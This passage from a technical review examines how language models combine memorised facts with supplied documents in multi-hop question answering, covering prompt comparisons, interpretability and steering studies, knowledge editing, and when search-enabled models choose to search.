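which matches the original figure apart from rounding. The apparent harm showed up only on the longer questions because the models happened to know more of those answers, so the restriction cost them more.

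With matching prompts, the supplied facts clearly help at one, two and three hops. The four-hop result is based on 12 questions and could be due to chance (p = 0.109).

The corrected comparison also has a weakness. A model that is forbidden to use its memory and is given no facts scores close to zero, so adding facts can hardly lower its score. At four hops, the score could fall by at most 0.061. The comparison shows that facts help a model that is forbidden to use its memory, which is almost guaranteed if the facts contain the answer.

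Supplied facts may, however, hurt performance when a model is also free to use its memory. On four-hop questions, models scored 0.425 with the facts under the permissive prompt, compared with 0.545 for free recall. But this comparison again uses the third prompt as its baseline, and the supplied facts contained complete answers to only four of the 12 questions. For a question about where the poet Alexander Pope is buried, the models received facts about Alexander von Humboldt, Jenson Button and Alex Salmond. Canedo has withdrawn the claim that context hurts but has not shown that it never does.

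### How to build a fair comparison

A fair comparison changes the facts or the instruction, but not both. In the first table of scores above, comparing cells within a column measures the effect of the facts, and comparing cells within a row measures the effect of the instruction. The withdrawn finding came from comparing the top left cell with the bottom right one, which differ in both.

The no-facts condition should keep the strict instruction, even if it sounds odd, and state that no facts are available. Researchers can easily leave this condition out. In *Know Or Not*, for example, Foo, Prasad and Khoo (2025) asked GPT-4o about Singapore government policies after removing the one entry that answered each question. They ran the no-context baseline only with their basic prompt, because their stricter prompts "explicitly require context".

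Foo and colleagues found that GPT-4o declined to answer 1.8% of the time with the basic prompt and no context, 40.2% with the basic prompt and retrieved passages, and 60.7% with a strict prompt and retrieved passages. Adding passages therefore raised the rate by about 38 points, and the stricter wording raised it by about 21 more.

Conditions also have to be compared on the same questions. In another of Canedo's experiments, F1 was 0.737 with 25 facts and 0.591 with the bare chain, but the two scores covered different sets of questions. The program skipped the 25-fact condition for any question with fewer than 25 facts, and the questions that remained were easier. On the 77 questions common to every condition, the bare chain scored 0.752 and the advantage of 25 facts disappeared.

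Matching prompts and questions can't fix a problem in how Canedo's questions were collected. All the one- and two-hop questions come from a benchmark called LC-QuAD 2.0, and all the longer ones from another, QALD-10. Any difference between two and three hops is therefore also a difference between benchmarks, and these two differ in other ways:

| | LC-QuAD 2.0 | QALD-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | 82 | 43 |
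| Average number of correct answers per question | 3.1 | 7.7 |
| Questions with all answers among the supplied facts | 76 | 16 |
| F1 without facts | 0.231 | 0.427 |
| F1 with correct facts | 0.710 | 0.270 |

The decline from one hop to four may therefore have little to do with reasoning, since the supplied facts contain fewer of the answers to questions with more hops. Canedo also uses "hop" more loosely, counting each relation in the database query as one. Only 11 of the 43 longer questions are plain chains like the one about *Jaws*. Others apply several conditions to the same entity.

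### What the strict instruction costs when the facts are right

In the first table, the score falls from 0.627 to 0.579 under the strict instruction, which suggests that an operator with a good search system would lose few correct answers by using it. However, Canedo warns against subtracting one score from the other because the two prompts also produce different answer formats.

The scoring program looks for a line starting with "Answer:", which the strict prompt requires. If there isn't one, a fallback tries to find the answer in ordinary prose. Only responses to the permissive prompt needed the fallback. The strict instruction appears to lower F1 by 0.045 when the fallback is on, but to raise it by 0.039 when the same responses are scored without it. Both results are statistically significant, so more trials wouldn't resolve the conflict.

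A better scorer would solve only part of the problem, because the required format may also affect accuracy. When Canedo asked for the supporting facts before the answer rather than after, F1 fell by 0.021. A proper test would use the same format under both prompts, and vary the restriction and the list of supporting facts separately.

Multiple-choice questions avoid the format problem. *MisleadQA* (Wang, Chu and colleagues, 2026) tested six open models with 8 to 32 billion parameters on questions with five options, including "Insufficient information". It compared a plain prompt with a strict one, which told the model to use only applicable context, not to correct it from outside knowledge, and to abstain if applicable context was missing or conflicting.

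Some passages were true but answered a slightly different question. For example, if the question was about California's minimum wage on 1 January 2015, the passage might give the figure for 2016. Other passages stated something false about the right date. Except in the last row, the table covers only questions that each model had answered correctly without any passage.

| Passage | Response | Plain prompt | Strict prompt |
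|---|---|---|---|
| True but about something else | Correct answer | 56.8% | 7.0% |
| True but about something else | Abstains | 12.2% | 77.9% |
| True but about something else | Wrong answer from the passage | 29.3% | 15.1% |
| False | Wrong answer from the passage | 75.4% | 69.4% |
| Correct | Correct answer | 98.7% | 91.3% |

When the prompt included a correct passage, the strict instruction lowered these models' scores by 7.4 percentage points (last row), a figure Canedo couldn't measure. Whether larger models would lose as much is unknown, and none of the questions was designed to be multi-hop. The instruction also combines several demands, so the loss can't be attributed to any one of them.

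When the passages were false, models gave the passage's answer slightly less often than before, even though the strict prompt required it. This suggests that the instruction made the models more cautious in general, as well as making them rely less on memory and more on context.

### Other wordings

Researchers compared instructions well before these models existed. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Context-faithful Prompting for Large Language Models*, tested GPT-3.5 on passages from Natural Questions with the answers swapped. One passage named Bosco instead of Lady Gaga as the performer at a Super Bowl halftime show. Their most unusual prompt attributed the passage to a man called Bob and asked who had performed "in Bob's opinion". They reasoned that a model can't answer a question about Bob's opinion without reading what he said.

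| Prompt | Memorisation ratio |
|---|---|
| Passage and question only | 35.2% |
| "Based on the given text" added to the question | 16.6% |
| Bob's opinion | 11.0% |
| Bob's opinion and an instruction to read the text | 9.1% |
| The same, with worked examples that contain false facts | 3.0% |

Adding worked examples with true facts to the plain prompt had the opposite effect. It raised the ratio from 35.2% to 53.3%, perhaps because memory and the passage agreed in every example.

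Zhou and colleagues also tried the prompts on the unaltered passages to check for side effects. Adding both Bob and the instruction raised exact match from 11.1% to 57.2%, but the share of responses that contained the right answer fell slightly, from 92.1% to 90.5%. The prompt had mainly changed how the model phrased its answers, so the rise in exact match was misleading. Canedo encountered the same problem three years later.

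The opinion prompt seems to have lost its advantage. In Foo and colleagues' test, GPT-4o declined 38.4% of the time with the opinion prompt, about the same as with the basic prompt, compared with 60.7% for a plain strict instruction. Foo and colleagues' task differed from Zhou and colleagues' in having no false passages, but Zhou and colleagues had found that the opinion prompt also helped get GPT-3.5 to decline.

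### How much belongs to the prompt and how much to the model

The wording of a prompt can outweigh everything else when it forbids one source outright. Canedo's models went from 0.299 to 0.035 without any change in what they knew. In *Three Regimes*, telling GPT-5.5 to use its own knowledge also reversed which source it usually followed. When a study tests a single prompt and reports the result as a trait of the model, that result mostly reflects the prompt.

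Scores differ more between models when the prompt doesn't restrict them to the supplied facts. With unrelated facts and the permissive prompt, GPT-5 scored 0.387 and Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 0.027. Under the strict prompt, the six models averaged 0.005, so none can have scored much above 0.03.

The wording of the instruction can also change how much a model's confidence in its own answer affects whether it follows a document. In *ClashEval*, Wu, Wu and Zou (2024) gave GPT-4 altered documents with either a strict instruction or a loose one that invited it to use reasonable judgment. With both instructions, GPT-4 followed the document less often when it was surer of its own answer, but the decline was steeper with the loose one.

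Even a firm instruction doesn't fully control whether a model relies on its memory or on the supplied text. Sun and colleagues found that changing the strength of their instructions moved scores up or down, but scores were still generally lower with contradicting passages than with agreeing ones. Wang and colleagues' models still picked the wrong answer from an inapplicable passage 15.1% of the time. *CUB* (Hagström, Kim and colleagues, 2025) compared seven methods of control, including prompting and further training, and found that most struggled to handle correct, conflicting and irrelevant context equally well.

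Canedo's models followed the strict prompt almost perfectly, while the models in *Masking in Multi-hop QA* used memory despite a similar instruction. Newer and larger models may follow instructions better. But Canedo supplied either the chain of facts or facts for a different question, and a model can easily detect that nothing in the prompt is relevant. When only one hop is missing, a model can fill it in from memory while apparently taking the rest from the prompt. Running the strict and permissive prompts on the same models with one fact removed would test this, and would reveal more about multi-hop questions than another comparison between supplying all the facts and supplying none.

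## How memory and context combine inside the model

The experiments described so far compare models' answers under different conditions. Researchers who have a model's weights can also read its internal states while it processes a question, and alter them to see whether the answer changes.

The models in these studies are transformers, which pass text through a stack of layers. Each token has a hidden state, a long list of numbers that every layer updates using attention heads and feed-forward blocks. Attention heads copy information from one token to another, so they can carry a name from a document to the place where the model is about to write its answer. Feed-forward blocks transform each token's state separately, and earlier research suggests that they store much of what a model learned in training.

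### Joining two facts from memory

The route that uses memory for both hops is the simplest to study because it involves no documents. In *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?*, Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues (2024) studied it using prompts such as "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is", where the bridge entity is Stevie Wonder and the answer is Lula. They looked for signs of the bridge entity in the model's hidden states. Any reasoning there is called latent because the model doesn't write it out. They tested three sizes of Llama 2 on 45,595 prompts of 52 types.

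To test the first hop, the researchers took the hidden state at the end of "the singer of 'Superstition'" and converted it into next-token probabilities, which a model normally does only after its last layer. They treated a higher probability of the first token of "Stevie Wonder" as stronger recall of him. They then replaced "Superstition" with "Thriller", or "the singer" with "a plagiarist", and counted how often the original prompt produced the stronger recall.

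To test the second hop, the researchers nudged the hidden state in the direction that most increased this recall and counted how often the model's predictions moved closer to those for "The mother of Stevie Wonder is".

The table gives the success rate at the best layer. Chance is 50% in every column.

| Llama 2 | First hop, song changed | First hop, relation changed | Second hop |
|---|---|---|---|
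| 7B | 71% | 63% | 64% |
| 13B | 72% | 64% | 65% |
| 70B | 78% | 76% | 61% |

Larger models recall the bridge entity more reliably, but they don't seem to make better use of it. In the 7B model, both tests succeeded on the same prompt up to 46% of the time when the song was changed, compared with 25% by chance. Yang and colleagues treat this as moderate evidence of two-hop reasoning. But the tests individually succeeded on 71% and 64% of prompts, so both would succeed on about 45% even if they were unrelated. Across the whole set, a prompt that passes the first test seems hardly more likely to pass the second. The evidence is stronger for certain types of question, such as the national anthem of the country led by a named president. In the 70B model, both tests succeeded more than 64% of the time for 12 of the 52 types.

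The second test is an intervention, so it can show that recalling the bridge affects what the model predicts. But it records only the direction of the change, not its size or whether the model then answers "Lula". It also examines one layer at a time, so it may miss reasoning spread over several layers.

In *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning*, Greenblatt (2026) checked the final answers of newer models. One question asks who won the Nobel Prize in Literature in the year 1900 plus the atomic number of rubidium. The model must recall that the number is 37 and then name the winner for 1937, without writing any intermediate steps. Few training texts are likely to contain such an odd combination, and always giving the most common answer would score below 5%.

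| Model | Two hops | Three hops |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 9.7% | 3.9% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 31% | 7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 60% | 34% |

All the models were at or near chance with four hops. The scores for Opus 4 and Gemini 3 Pro come from prompts that count from 1 to 300 after the question. The numbers add no information but give the model more tokens to compute over, and they raised Gemini's two-hop score from 46% to 60%. Greenblatt couldn't switch off Gemini's written reasoning, only discourage it through the prompt, so there is a small chance some of it went undetected. Even so, the results are good evidence that models can join remembered facts internally and that this ability has improved a lot since GPT-4.

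Greenblatt also tried putting the facts in the prompt, with a table for each hop. Claude Opus 4.5, which had done worse than Opus 4 from memory, answered two- and three-hop questions perfectly when the prompt repeated the problem and the tables. This version of the task needs only string matching, but the result suggests that such a model has less trouble following the chain than recalling a fact partway through.

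Smaller models can fail to combine facts even when the prompt supplies them. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) tested research models with 8 billion parameters, trained on a trillion tokens. The prompt gave three people's birth years and three statements that one person was born in the same year as another, followed by a question that required combining one birth year with one of those statements. Only the standard transformers beat the 33.3% expected from guessing. They scored about 50%, and lost most of that advantage when the prompt also included 500 tokens of background text.

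### Why a model can know both facts and still fail

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, trained small transformers from scratch on invented facts. The training data stated every fact on its own but included two-hop questions about only some of them. The models learned to answer new two-hop questions if the second fact had served as a second hop in training. If that fact had appeared only on its own, accuracy stayed near chance no matter how long training continued.

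The proposed explanation is that the lower layers find the bridge entity, and the upper layers then have to find the second fact. When a model learns a fact in isolation, the lower layers do the whole look-up and the upper layers only pass on the result, so the upper layers never learn to look up that fact.

In one experiment, researchers replaced the hidden state for the bridge entity, which links the two hops, with one taken from a different fact about the same entity. Late in training, the models usually still answered correctly, so the first hop was working. In another experiment, the researchers made the upper and lower layers share weights, which let the upper layers use everything the lower layers had learned. The models then succeeded on every type of two-hop question.

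These models had only eight layers, and larger ones may work differently. *Layer-Order Inversion* (2026) questions whether large models resolve the hops in such a neat order. But *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) found a similar failure in Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o. After fine-tuning on invented facts, the models couldn't combine two invented facts, but they could combine an invented fact with a natural one. Zhang and colleagues' account would explain this if the natural fact came second, because the model may have learned to use it in that position during its original training.

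### Editing the first hop or the second

If the two hops happen at different depths, it should matter where in the model a new fact is stored. He, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested this on GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, in *On the Limitations of Rank-One Model Editing in Answering Multi-hop Questions*. Rank-one editing makes a small change to the weights of one feed-forward block so that the model recalls a new fact about a given subject.

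One question asks which country the tallest building in the world is in. A first-hop edit changes the model so that the tallest building is the Eiffel Tower, which makes the correct answer France. A second-hop edit leaves the Burj Khalifa as the tallest building but moves it to Spain. The table gives the model's accuracy in per cent on 240 first-hop edits and 359 second-hop edits from MQuAKE when it was prompted to answer directly.

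| Layer edited | First hop changed: edited fact alone | First hop changed: two-hop question | Second hop changed: edited fact alone | Second hop changed: two-hop question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 92.5 | 28.3 | 79.7 | 3.9 |
| 10 | 89.6 | 22.5 | 72.1 | 6.7 |
| 15 | 72.5 | 14.2 | 52.6 | 8.9 |
| 20 | 31.7 | 3.3 | 28.1 | 10.0 |
| Six layers from 5 to 20 | 97.5 | 23.3 | 91.6 | 39.8 |

Editing an early layer works better for the first hop, and editing a late layer works better for the second. Late edits are less reliable overall, since the model often fails to state the new fact when the question is reworded. Dividing the two-hop score by the score for the edited fact alone roughly corrects for this. Between layer 5 and layer 20, this ratio rises from 5% to 36% for second-hop edits and falls from 31% to 10% for first-hop edits. This fits the idea that the model finds the bridge entity only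 after it has passed the layer holding the second fact.

Copying the edit into six layers raised the average two-hop score from 16.1%, with an edit at layer 5 only, to 31.6%, because the fact was then available at more than one depth. But the copies damaged other facts stored in the model. The score on a separate test of whether similar subjects kept their original facts fell from 76.3% to 17.0%.

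The model also tended to stop at the edited fact, so it might answer "Eiffel Tower" when the question asked for a country. With a first-hop edit at layer 5, removing the bridge entity from the possible answers would have corrected many of the failed answers. These corrected answers made up 30% of all answers that were correct after the removal, compared with 3% in the unedited model.

Because the researchers changed the weights directly, the experiment shows that the depth at which a new fact is stored affects whether the model can use it in a chain, but not where GPT-J had stored the original facts. The main results don't include a score for the unedited model, so some of the failures may not be caused by the edits.

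Putting facts in the prompt avoids the problem of depth, at least in principle, because attention heads in many layers can read from it. The small open models in the *Context-DPO* study answered more than half of their MQuAKE questions correctly when the prompt contained the edited fact. But that study used newer models and a different selection of questions, so a fair comparison has to give the same model the same facts both ways.

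### The same facts in the weights or in the prompt

Yang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning vs. RAG for Multi-Hop Question Answering with Novel Knowledge*, made this comparison using Wikipedia descriptions of events from 2024, after the models' training data ended. They gave three models the new information through further training on the articles, further training on questions and answers about the events, or retrieved passages in the prompt. Each question had four options, so guessing would score 25%.

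| Model | Nothing added | Trained on articles | Passages in prompt | Trained on questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 27.6% | 32.0% | 65.4% | 81.3% |
| Llama 2 7B | 27.8% | 32.9% | 67.2% | 83.2% |
| Llama 2 7B Instruct | 32.6% | 39.2% | 75.3% | 88.4% |

Training on the articles helped little, while supplying passages more than doubled every score. Results were similar on QASC, the set of two-hop science questions, where training on 17 million science sentences changed accuracy by at most about 2 points in any subject and retrieval added 24 to 36 points.

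The last column may not show that a model can answer better from facts in its weights than from facts in the prompt, because training on questions teaches more than facts. DeepSeek-R1 wrote the training questions and GPT-4 wrote the test questions, both from the same descriptions of events. The model trained on these questions could have learned the events, the question format, or patterns common to the correct and incorrect options that language models write. It also had a new output layer trained to pick an option, while the other versions had to predict the right letter. Training on questions about unrelated events would show how much of the gain came from practice at the task.

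The two language models also wrote each question from a chunk of about 200 tokens. A single retrieved passage could therefore contain every fact needed, which makes retrieval easier than it is for questions that need facts from separate articles.

In *Understanding Parametric Knowledge Injection in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Tang, Wu, Han and colleagues (2025) ran a closer comparison on 2WikiMultiHopQA and HotpotQA. They trained a small set of extra weights, called an adapter, for each gold passage, using the passage, a rewritten version and three question-and-answer pairs about it. For each question, they added the adapters for its gold passages to the model, put the passages in the prompt, or did both.

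The table gives the percentage of correct answers on the first 300 questions of each benchmark. Another model graded the answers, and its grades matched human grades on 96.7% of a sample.

| Benchmark | Model | Neither | Weights only | Prompt only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | Llama 3.2 1B | 21.0 | 23.3 | 39.3 | 46.0 |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | Qwen2.5 1.5B | 14.0 | 18.3 | 28.3 | 40.0 |
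| 2WikiMultiHopQA | Qwen2.5 7B | 25.0 | 30.7 | 57.0 | 64.0 |
| HotpotQA | Llama 3.2 1B | 16.0 | 21.7 | 63.7 | 69.3 |
| HotpotQA | Qwen2.5 1.5B | 13.3 | 15.0 | 53.7 | 67.0 |
| HotpotQA | Qwen2.5 7B | 20.3 | 32.3 | 67.3 | 80.7 |

The same passages helped far more when placed in the prompt than when stored in the weights. Earlier studies had found the opposite on some benchmarks, but they used F1, which penalises long answers. In one example, about a singer who had fractured her nose, the answer "her nose" gets an F1 of 1, while "her nose, as she fractured it and lost some teeth" gets only 0.33. Adapters tend to shorten answers, which raised their F1 scores.

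Using both sources worked best in every row, but this may partly reflect practice at answering questions, since the adapters had also trained on question-and-answer pairs. Tang and colleagues therefore trained one general adapter on a sample of the same material and added it to the models that had the passages only in the prompt. They conclude that these models still fell short of those with both sources, but that isn't true of every model. On 2WikiMultiHopQA, the general adapter raised Qwen2.5 1.5B from 28.3% to 47.3%, above its 40.0% with both sources, and the advantage of using both almost vanished for Llama. Using both still gave Qwen2.5 7B an advantage of 9.7 points on 2WikiMultiHopQA and 7.3 on HotpotQA, so the passage-specific weights seem to help the largest model.

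Even that benefit may have little to do with joining facts from two sources. The weights and the prompt held the same passages, so the adapters may have helped by giving the model a second reading of them. Repeating the passages in the prompt would be a useful control, since repetition helped Greenblatt's models.

The adapters barely stored the facts, and a model has little chance of combining facts it can't state. The poor results for weights alone therefore don't show that models can't combine facts stored this way. Tang and colleagues also wrote questions about 300 news articles from 2025. On single-fact questions, Qwen2.5 7B scored 13.7% with nothing added, 21.7% with the adapters and 74.0% with the articles in the prompt. On multi-hop questions, it scored 18.0%, 19.0% and 65.7%.

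### Attention heads that serve both sources

Earlier research proposed that when a model's memory conflicts with a document, some attention heads promote the remembered answer and others promote the document's answer. Li, Chen and Tong (2025), in *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models*, tested this by knocking out one head at a time, which means setting its output to zero. If the document's answer then becomes more likely, the head had been suppressing it.

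One study used questions about capital cities and two kinds of contradiction: a single false sentence and a coherent false paragraph. In Gemma 2B, it selected the four attention heads whose removal most increased the probability of the document's answer when the contradiction was a single sentence. When the contradiction was a paragraph, removing two of those four heads lowered that probability. Removing one of these two raised the probability by 0.13 with the sentence and lowered it by 0.17 with the paragraph. So the same head can favour memory with one prompt and context with another.

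Heads also affect one another. When the model was given a false paragraph, the true remembered answer had a probability of 0.03. Knocking out the head whose removal helped most raised this to 0.12, and knocking out the top three raised it to 0.24. Knocking out the top ten raised it to only 0.14, although removing each of the ten on its own had helped. Changing an early head alters the input to later heads, which can change their roles.

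Li and colleagues run the model twice. The first run records the output of a few heads that had a consistent effect across all types of prompt, and the second adds scaled copies of those outputs. With this method, Gemma gave the true answer despite a false paragraph an average of 73.4% of the time across six kinds of fact, up from 0.2% without it. Instructing the model to rely on memory raised the rate to only 10.5%. The remembered answer was therefore still available inside the model, even though it almost never gave that answer without intervention.

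Both experiments test causation by changing a component and measuring the effect on the answer. They show that certain heads can affect whether the model answers from memory or from context, but not that those heads alone determine it. The conflicts all concerned single facts, and a head that changes roles between two prompts could also change roles between two hops of the same question.

### Tracking reliance from word to word

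Other studies look for the balance between memory and context in the hidden state as a whole. Earlier work represented the choice between them with a single direction, meaning a pattern across the hidden state's numbers that can be more or less present at each token. Because this direction ran from context to memory, a model that used both sources equally looked the same as one that used neither.

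Islam, Atanasova and Augenstein (2025), in *Multi-Step Knowledge Interaction Analysis via Rank-2 Subspace Disentanglement*, used two perpendicular directions, one for memory and one for context. They found these directions by comparing a model's hidden states when the prompt told it to use only memory, only context, or both. They then measured both directions at every token while three open models explained their answers.

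The explanations mostly began closer to the context direction, then drew on both context and memory, with a slight lean toward memory. At the final answer, models leaned toward context when the two conflicted and toward memory when they agreed. Asking for a chain of thought left the context score about the same and reduced the memory score on three of the four datasets.

These scores are correlational. They show that a hidden state resembles those produced when the model is told to use memory, which doesn't prove that a particular word came from memory. The word-by-word curves are also limited because Islam and colleagues scaled the two scores to add up to 1 at each token. A rise in one therefore always appears as a fall in the other, which hides some of what the second direction was meant to reveal.

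Changing the hidden states along the memory and context directions provides causal evidence. A judge model found unsupported or false content in 243 of 450 responses based on supplied documents. Reducing the memory component lowered this number to 202, and strengthening the context component as well lowered it to 193. The memory direction therefore contributes to these errors, but most of them remained after both changes.

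Two of the four datasets require more than one hop. On one of them, MultihopFakepedia, changing Llama 3.1 8B's hidden states gave the same answer as an explicit instruction in 87% to 92% of cases, depending on the source, so the directions can control the final answer to a multi-hop question. But the researchers didn't mark which words belonged to which hop, so the curves can't show a model taking the bridge entity from a document and the next fact from memory.

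### One direction for choosing a source

In October 2026, Lou, Hu and colleagues reported in *Which Knowledge Should LLMs Trust?* that a single direction in a model's hidden states can shift its answers toward either memory or a supplied passage. They gave a model the same questions with and without a contradicting passage, averaged the hidden states at the end of each kind of prompt, and used the difference between the averages as the steering direction. Adding a multiple of this direction to the hidden state at one layer pushes the model toward memory, and subtracting it pushes the model toward the passage.

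The table shows how often four models answered from memory and how often they answered from the passage, before and after steering toward each source. The passages come from Natural Questions, with their answers swapped for different ones.

| Model | Remembered answer | Passage's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 33.7% → 56.8% | 49.4% → 55.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | 46.5% → 54.6% | 36.7% → 56.0% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 32.8% → 80.9% | 52.6% → 65.4% |
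| Mistral 7B | 42.2% → 59.0% | 45.8% → 60.2% |

The direction also worked on other datasets of conflicting facts without being recalculated. In tests with retrieved documents, it raised Llama's score from 62% to 82% on a benchmark where the documents are deliberately false and the right response is to follow them. On a benchmark with ordinary, noisy search results, it raised the score only from 23.7% to 25.8%.

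It is less clear that the direction represents a choice between conflicting sources. Lou and colleagues calculated similar directions from passages that agreed with the model's memory. On one dataset, steering with the original direction raised the rate of remembered answers from 15.9% to 86.5%, and steering with the direction from agreeing passages raised it to 72.6%. Much of the effect may come from a signal that the prompt contains a passage. When there was no conflict, steering reduced accuracy on questions the model had always answered correctly to between 80.8% and 98.0%, depending on the dataset and the source the model was steered toward.

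Steering the model along this direction can change its answer. The researchers describe the direction as a useful control rather than a complete mechanism, since attention heads and feed-forward blocks may contribute in other ways. They learned the direction from single facts and report no separate results for multi-hop questions.

A multi-hop question would be a harder test. In the Ridley Scott example, the model must take the director from the document and his birthplace from memory to answer "South Shields". Steering the model toward memory might make it return to Spielberg and answer "Cincinnati", while steering it toward the document might stop it from recalling any birthplace. Steering one hop without affecting the other would be good evidence that the model selects a source separately for each fact.

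## Models that decide for themselves when to search

In most of the experiments so far, a researcher or a fixed program chose which documents the model saw. Many current systems instead give the model a search tool and let it decide when to use it. If asked where the director of *Jaws* was born, such a model might answer "Cincinnati" without searching. It might search for "Steven Spielberg birthplace", which takes the first hop from memory and only the second from a document. Or it might look up the film to find Spielberg's name, then stop searching and give his birthplace from memory. Memory can therefore affect whether the model searches, what it searches for, when it stops and what it answers.

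The log of searches and opened pages helps to tell these cases apart. If nothing the model retrieved mentions Cincinnati, the answer came from memory or a guess. If a page does mention it, the answer could have come from either the page or memory.

### Retrieval only for obscure subjects

In *When Not to Trust Language Models*, Mallen, Asai and colleagues (2022) made an early argument for searching selectively. They expected models to memorise facts that people often discuss online and to miss many of the rest. To test this, they built PopQA, a set of 14,000 questions, and ran ten models on it. The models recalled facts about popular entities well but did poorly on obscure ones.

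Adaptive retrieval fetched documents only when an entity's popularity fell below a threshold, set separately for each type of fact. The best version used a GPT-3 model and scored 46.5% on PopQA, 5.3% higher than any method that treated all questions alike. Models with fewer than 10 billion parameters gained much less because they could answer so few questions from memory that the rule triggered retrieval almost every time.

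A rule outside the model determined whether to search, based on the popularity of an entity named in the question. This works for "Where was Steven Spielberg born?" but less well for the two-hop version, which names only a film he directed, because a film's popularity is a poor guide to whether a model knows its director's birthplace.

### How often commercial models search

A model that decides when to search can fail to search for something it doesn't know, or search for something it already knows. Pathirage and Srijomkwan (2026), in *Confident Fools or Careful Searchers?*, measured both errors with 400 multiple-choice questions. Half were about widely known facts, and half were about news from 17 and 18 November 2025, which the models had probably not seen in training. The table leaves out Claude 3.5 Haiku and Gemini 2.5 Flash because their search records were unreliable.

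| Model | Searched on well-known facts | Searched on recent news | Declined on recent news without searching |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 1.0% | 91.5% | 2.0% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 1.0% | 90.0% | 3.5% |
| Mistral Small | 0.0% | 20.4% | 47.1% |

Mistral Small was right on 38 of the 39 news questions it searched for, so a search would probably have answered many of the questions it didn't search for. The comparison between products is loose because Mistral was prompted to search only for current information or obscure facts, while a programming error kept GPT-5 mini from receiving that instruction.

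Models also searched more often when a news question contained a cue such as "2025" or "recent". GPT-5 mini searched 98% of the time with a cue and 82% without one, while Mistral Small searched 34% and 2% of the time. These questions each asked for a single fact, and models could miss the need to search more often when a question takes several hops. For example, "Where was the UK prime minister's spouse born?" depends on who is currently prime minister, but no word in the question signals that the answer can change.

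In *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents*, Amani, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave four newer models the same 1,000 everyday prompts. GPT-5.3-chat searched on 140 of them, DeepSeek-v4-flash on 584, Grok-4.3 on 766 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 825. Developers' instructions explain part of such differences. When o4-mini received GPT-5.3-chat's instructions about when to search, it searched on 478 prompts instead of 634, still far more often than GPT-5.3-chat did.

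To test whether searching had helped, Amani and colleagues reran the searched prompts with search switched off. GPT-5.3-chat's average factuality score fell from 3.50 to 2.81 out of 5. Claude's rose slightly, from 3.29 to 3.41, although its answers became less complete. Claude may therefore have searched on many prompts it could have answered from memory. But the scores came from a judge model that was within one point of human graders only 67–77% of the time, so Claude's 0.12-point rise is weak evidence.

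Xie, Gopinath and colleagues (2026), in *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models*, found clearer signs of wasted effort. On answerable questions, o4-mini scored 62.5% without search and 73.2% with it. Its accuracy levelled off at about seven searches, but costs kept rising as they raised the limit to 19. They also warn that search makes models answer questions that have no answer. Most of that effect comes from one small model, Hermes3-3B, whose rate of correct abstention fell from 60.8% to 27.5%. The other eight models' rates fell by about 2.5 points on average.

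### WebDetective: questions without directions

The *Jaws* question tells a searcher what to do, which is to find the director and then find where that person was born. Song, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Deep Search*, point out that many multi-hop benchmarks give this kind of help. Their own benchmark, WebDetective, has 200 questions that don't describe the route. One simply asks who Kane Cornes's father is. In the Wikipedia pages available to the model, the intended route runs from Kane to his brother Chad, from Chad to his stepmother Nicole, and from Nicole to her husband, Graham Cornes. (This is a good inference but not a certain one, because brothers can have different fathers.)

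They built the questions as follows:

1. Take a one-hop question about a Wikipedia article and remove the direct link between its subject and its answer.
2. Find the shortest other route between them through Wikipedia's links.
3. Keep the question only if Qwen3-235B fails to answer it from memory, succeeds with all the evidence on the route, and fails again when any one piece is missing.
4. Have two researchers check the surviving questions. They reviewed about 450 and kept 200, most of which need two or three hops.

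The pages are also written so that each name on the route appears only on the page before it. A model can learn about Nicole only from Chad's page, so it can't find her with a lucky search.

Hiding names doesn't stop a model from remembering them, so the scoring takes memory into account. For each fact on the route that the model didn't read, Song and colleagues ask for it separately, for example by having the model complete "Kane Cornes has brother". A model has sufficient knowledge for a question if it has read or can recall every fact on the route. Whether it then uses that knowledge is a separate score:

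$F1_{use} = \frac{2R}{S + A}$

Here $S$ is the number of questions for which the model has sufficient knowledge, $A$ is the number it tries to answer, and $R$ is the number it gets right with sufficient knowledge. A similar formula scores whether the model declines when its knowledge is insufficient. Because the counts are whole numbers out of 200, they can be worked out from the published scores. For GPT-5, $S$ is 158, $A$ is 197 and $R$ is 88, which gives the published 49.58%. The last two columns of the table come from this calculation. All figures are percentages of the 200 questions.

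| Model | Sufficient knowledge | Right answer | Right without sufficient knowledge | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 79.0 | 50.5 | 6.5 | 1.5 |
| Grok-4 | 74.0 | 50.5 | 8.5 | 24.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 74.0 | 44.5 | 7.0 | 19.5 |
| Qwen3-235B | 72.5 | 21.5 | 1.0 | 3.0 |
| o3-Pro | 71.0 | 56.0 | 14.5 | 3.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 65.5 | 28.5 | 9.5 | 11.5 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 16.0 | 24.0 | 18.5 | 13.5 |

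Most models had the knowledge they needed far more often than they answered correctly. Qwen3-235B had the largest gap, with sufficient knowledge for 72.5% of the questions and correct answers to 21.5%. The models also seldom recognised when their knowledge was insufficient. GPT-5 had insufficient knowledge for 21% of the questions but declined to answer only 1.5%. All these models date from 2025 or earlier, and current ones probably do better.

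About a quarter of o3-Pro's right answers, and more than three quarters of gpt-oss-120b's, came without sufficient knowledge (fourth column). Direct recall is a likely explanation. The separate checks test knowledge of the steps on the route, but each question began as a one-hop question, and a model may remember that Graham is Kane's father without knowing anything about Chad or Nicole. Qwen3-235B almost never answered this way, as we would expect, because the builders had discarded the questions it could answer from memory, though not those that other models could answer this way. Some of the answers that appear to be recalled may instead be guesses or come from other routes through the pages, so it would help to run every model without search.

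The 2026 version of the paper describes an extra check that credits models for finding other routes. However, its model scores are the same as those in Song and colleagues' 2025 preprint, which doesn't mention this check, so it is unclear whether the scores include it.

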